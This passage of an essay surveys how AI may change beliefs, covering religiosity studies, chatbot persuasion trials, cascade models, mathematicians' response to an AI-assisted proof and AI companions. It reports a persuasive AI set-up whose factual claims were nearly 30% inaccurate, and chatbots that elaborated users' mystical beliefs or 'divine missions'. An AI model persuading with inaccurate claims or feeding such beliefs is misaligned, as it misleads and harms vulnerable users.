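| 68 countries | Over 2 million survey answers, 2006–2019 | Where robots were common, religion's importance fell by about 3% a decade; where they were rare, it hardly changed |
| 110 American metropolitan areas | Over 1 million people, 2008–2016 | A similar decline where the number of robots grew fastest |
| New Zealand | 69,021 people, 2009–2020 | People whose jobs involved much more AI than average had 45% lower odds of believing in God |
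| A food factory in Indonesia | 238 workers over three weeks | Workers who used AI more were less religious a week later (correlation −0.24) |
| An experiment | 1,371 people | People who read about AI scored 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale of religious conviction than people who read about other science |

The agreement between such different settings is impressive, and the country figures hold after adjustment for wealth, mobile phones and electricity. But the effects are slow. At 3% a decade, the importance of religion would take about 35 years to fall by a tenth.

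The New Zealand figure of 45% also mostly reflects which people take which jobs. Jackson and colleagues had no direct measure of AI use there, so they used the importance of programming in each occupation as a proxy. Programmers may have been less religious before they learned to program. When the researchers followed the same people over time, moving into more exposed work lowered the odds of belief by only about 2%.

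In the experiment, participants rated statements such as "Reading this strengthens my religious conviction". A low score therefore means that an article did not strengthen someone's faith, not that it weakened it. The articles on other science included one on photosynthesis, which a believer might well take as a sign of God's handiwork. Few believers would see ChatGPT that way, but reading about it could leave their faith unchanged.

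Jackson and colleagues point out that Marx, Weber, Durkheim and Freud all expected industrial technology to destroy religion, and that it did not. They think automation may prove these writers right in industrialised countries. Their country data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, so the studies cover very little of the AI that most people now use.

### What a chatbot can talk people out of

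Experiments on persuasion test newer systems and leave less doubt about cause, because researchers randomly assign what each participant discusses with the AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked with it about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

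On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is a fall of about a fifth. In the first study, the change had not faded when participants answered again ten days and two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduce the main sample from 2,190 believers to 2,044 but leave the size and persistence of the effect about the same.

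The result contradicts a common view that people hold conspiracy theories to meet a psychological need and so can't be argued out of them. According to a later trial on antisemitic conspiracy theories, published by the Anti-Defamation League, the original effect came mainly from the facts the AI supplied.

Even after belief fell by a fifth, most people who argued with the AI in the first study still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false; only 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, whose belief fell by about 6 points. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points. These last two figures are a better guide than the headline result to how far a chatbot could shift a whole belief system.

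Political opinions also moved, but the change was less lasting. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, far more than tailoring arguments to the individual did. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion about 16 points on average by filling the conversation with factual claims, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

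Elections are a harder test of persuasion because voters have usually heard the arguments already. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 American election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

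Human persuaders can also produce lasting effects. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A chatbot's main advantage is that it can talk to far more people. Outside an experiment, though, people choose whom they talk to, nobody pays them to listen, and rival chatbots can argue the other side. These trials are good evidence that a short conversation can shift an opinion, but no trial has yet shown a chatbot replacing someone's religion or ideology.

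### How belief can collapse without new technology

Belief changes by small amounts when measured in individuals. But whole societies have sometimes changed within weeks, and sociologists and economists can explain this without assuming any sudden change in individuals or in technology.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. That makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

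If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still break a window, but nobody would join in and the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

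A new technology could start such a cascade by lowering a few thresholds, for example by making it a little safer to speak out, but a rumour or a warm evening could also start one. As with Zeeman's dog, a sudden change in behaviour need not have a sudden cause. In this model, such changes are hard to predict because a forecaster would need to know individual thresholds, and a survey average would not show the single threshold that determines whether the cascade continues.

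The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He distinguished what people privately want from what they say in public, and called the difference preference falsification. He borrowed the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window to avoid trouble. If most shopkeepers do this, they appear to one another to be communists, and the regime looks secure even to people who hate it.

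A few thousand people demonstrated in Leipzig in late September 1989. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, and several hundred thousand did so by early November, when the Berlin Wall opened. Each larger crowd made it safer for the next group to join. Kuran cites a survey from a year later in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and 5% said they had expected it.

No leap in technology preceded these events. Most East Germans had watched West German television for years, and the broadcasts may even have helped the regime. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) compared regions that could receive them with the area around Dresden, which could not, and found that viewers were more satisfied with life under communism. They seem to have watched mainly for entertainment.

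Kuran's account suggests that the collapse in 1989 mostly ended a pretence of belief in communism, because private support had worn away long before. In East Germany, church membership fell under official pressure from more than 90% of the population in 1950 to around 30% by 1989. If most of the people outside the churches had been hiding their faith, they could have returned once it was safe, but few did. Over those four decades, the state had changed people's beliefs about God much more deeply than their beliefs about the state itself.

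People may be hiding their opinions today as well. In *How Many Atheists Are There?*, Will Gervais and Maxine Najle (2018) gave Americans lists of statements and asked only how many applied to them, so that nobody had to admit to any one statement. Some lists included not believing in God. By comparing the totals, they estimated that about 26% of Americans were atheists, compared with roughly 3 to 11% in ordinary polls. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the share of Americans who say they believe in God could fall quickly without many people changing their minds.

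An experiment in Saudi Arabia supports the idea that people act differently once they learn what others really think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn et al., 2020) reports that 87% of a group of married men in Riyadh thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. Of the men who were then told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

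### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have recently experienced the kind of technical jump that the predictions describe. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians had considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

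Some convictions changed quickly. By 11 September 2026, ten weeks before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already accepted that AI can solve major problems. They set out their position, with Terence Tao among the signatories, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Solving a famous problem had long been the surest sign of a great mathematician. The medallists now called it only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

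The medallists of 2026 were defending a conviction that mathematicians had held for decades, although it could look like a retreat after a lost contest. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that the controversy over their proof had less to do with doubt about whether it was right than with a desire for human understanding. That conviction had been easier to hold when solving a problem and understanding it usually went together.

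The standard of truth did not change either. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. Mathematicians accepted it anyway, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the same reader could finish in three days. A reader could follow every line and still not understand why the theorem is true, so the medallists' complaint still applies.

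The sharpest dispute is over who deserves credit. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The mathematicians' position rests partly on the principle that an author must be able to take responsibility for errors. It also protects their careers, because universities hire and promote people for the theorems they prove.

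Within months, mathematicians changed their minds about what machines can do, and they changed their working habits almost as fast, but they kept their ideas of proof and of purpose. A calm outcome was more likely in mathematics than in morals or religion, because a proof checker can settle whether a result is correct and nothing comparable exists for moral or religious claims. Senior medallists also have less to lose than students deciding whether to enter the field, and a profession's values can change as its membership changes.

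### The Church's response

The Catholic Church has applied its existing beliefs to AI. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that people must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said that many of the ethical principles needed for AI are already known but that the world lacks institutions to apply them, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026).

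The Pope chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial labour, in 1891, more than forty years after Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto*. *Magnifica Humanitas* appeared three and a half years after ChatGPT. By this rough measure, the cultural lag that Ogburn described is now much shorter, at least for official statements.

An institution's members can change their minds while its teaching stays the same. In 1968 Pope Paul VI confirmed the Catholic Church's ban on artificial contraception, eight years after American regulators approved the contraceptive pill. *The Revolution in Birth Control Practices of U.S. Roman Catholics* (Westoff and Bumpass, 1973) found that the share of young married Catholic women using methods the Church forbade rose from 30% in 1955 to 68% in 1970. This fifteen-year change is one of the fastest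 well-measured cases of a technology helping to change religious practice. Most of these women remained Catholics and kept the rest of the belief system after giving up this one rule.

### Companions and chatbot prophets

New attachments to AI are spreading faster than that. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In it, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Hardly anyone could have done either in a comparable way before late 2022. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a one-time survey can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most of them a chatbot was an addition to human company.

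People usually join a new religion through close ties, so companionship with chatbots could affect what people believe. A small number of users have already found spiritual meaning in chatbots. In May 2025, Miles Klee described in *Rolling Stone* people whose partners believed that ChatGPT had revealed cosmic secrets to them or given them a divine mission. Later that year, Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* traced online groups whose members shared mystical writings by their chatbots, often about spirals and awakening, along with prompts that would produce the same persona in someone else's chatbot.

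These reports show that such groups exist, but not how many people belong to them or how long they stay. The groups also differ from the AI-invented religion that Amodei fears, because the chatbots mostly elaborated on what users brought to them, and the themes came largely from existing New Age spirituality. Some of the people involved seem to have been mentally ill. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over half a million people, although the company could not tell how many of them had been ill before they used ChatGPT.

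Attempts to build a religion around AI have done badly so far. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for a godlike AI, closed it around the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023. In experiments at a Buddhist and a Taoist temple, worshippers found robot preachers less credible than human ones, and those who heard a robot preach showed less religious commitment afterwards.
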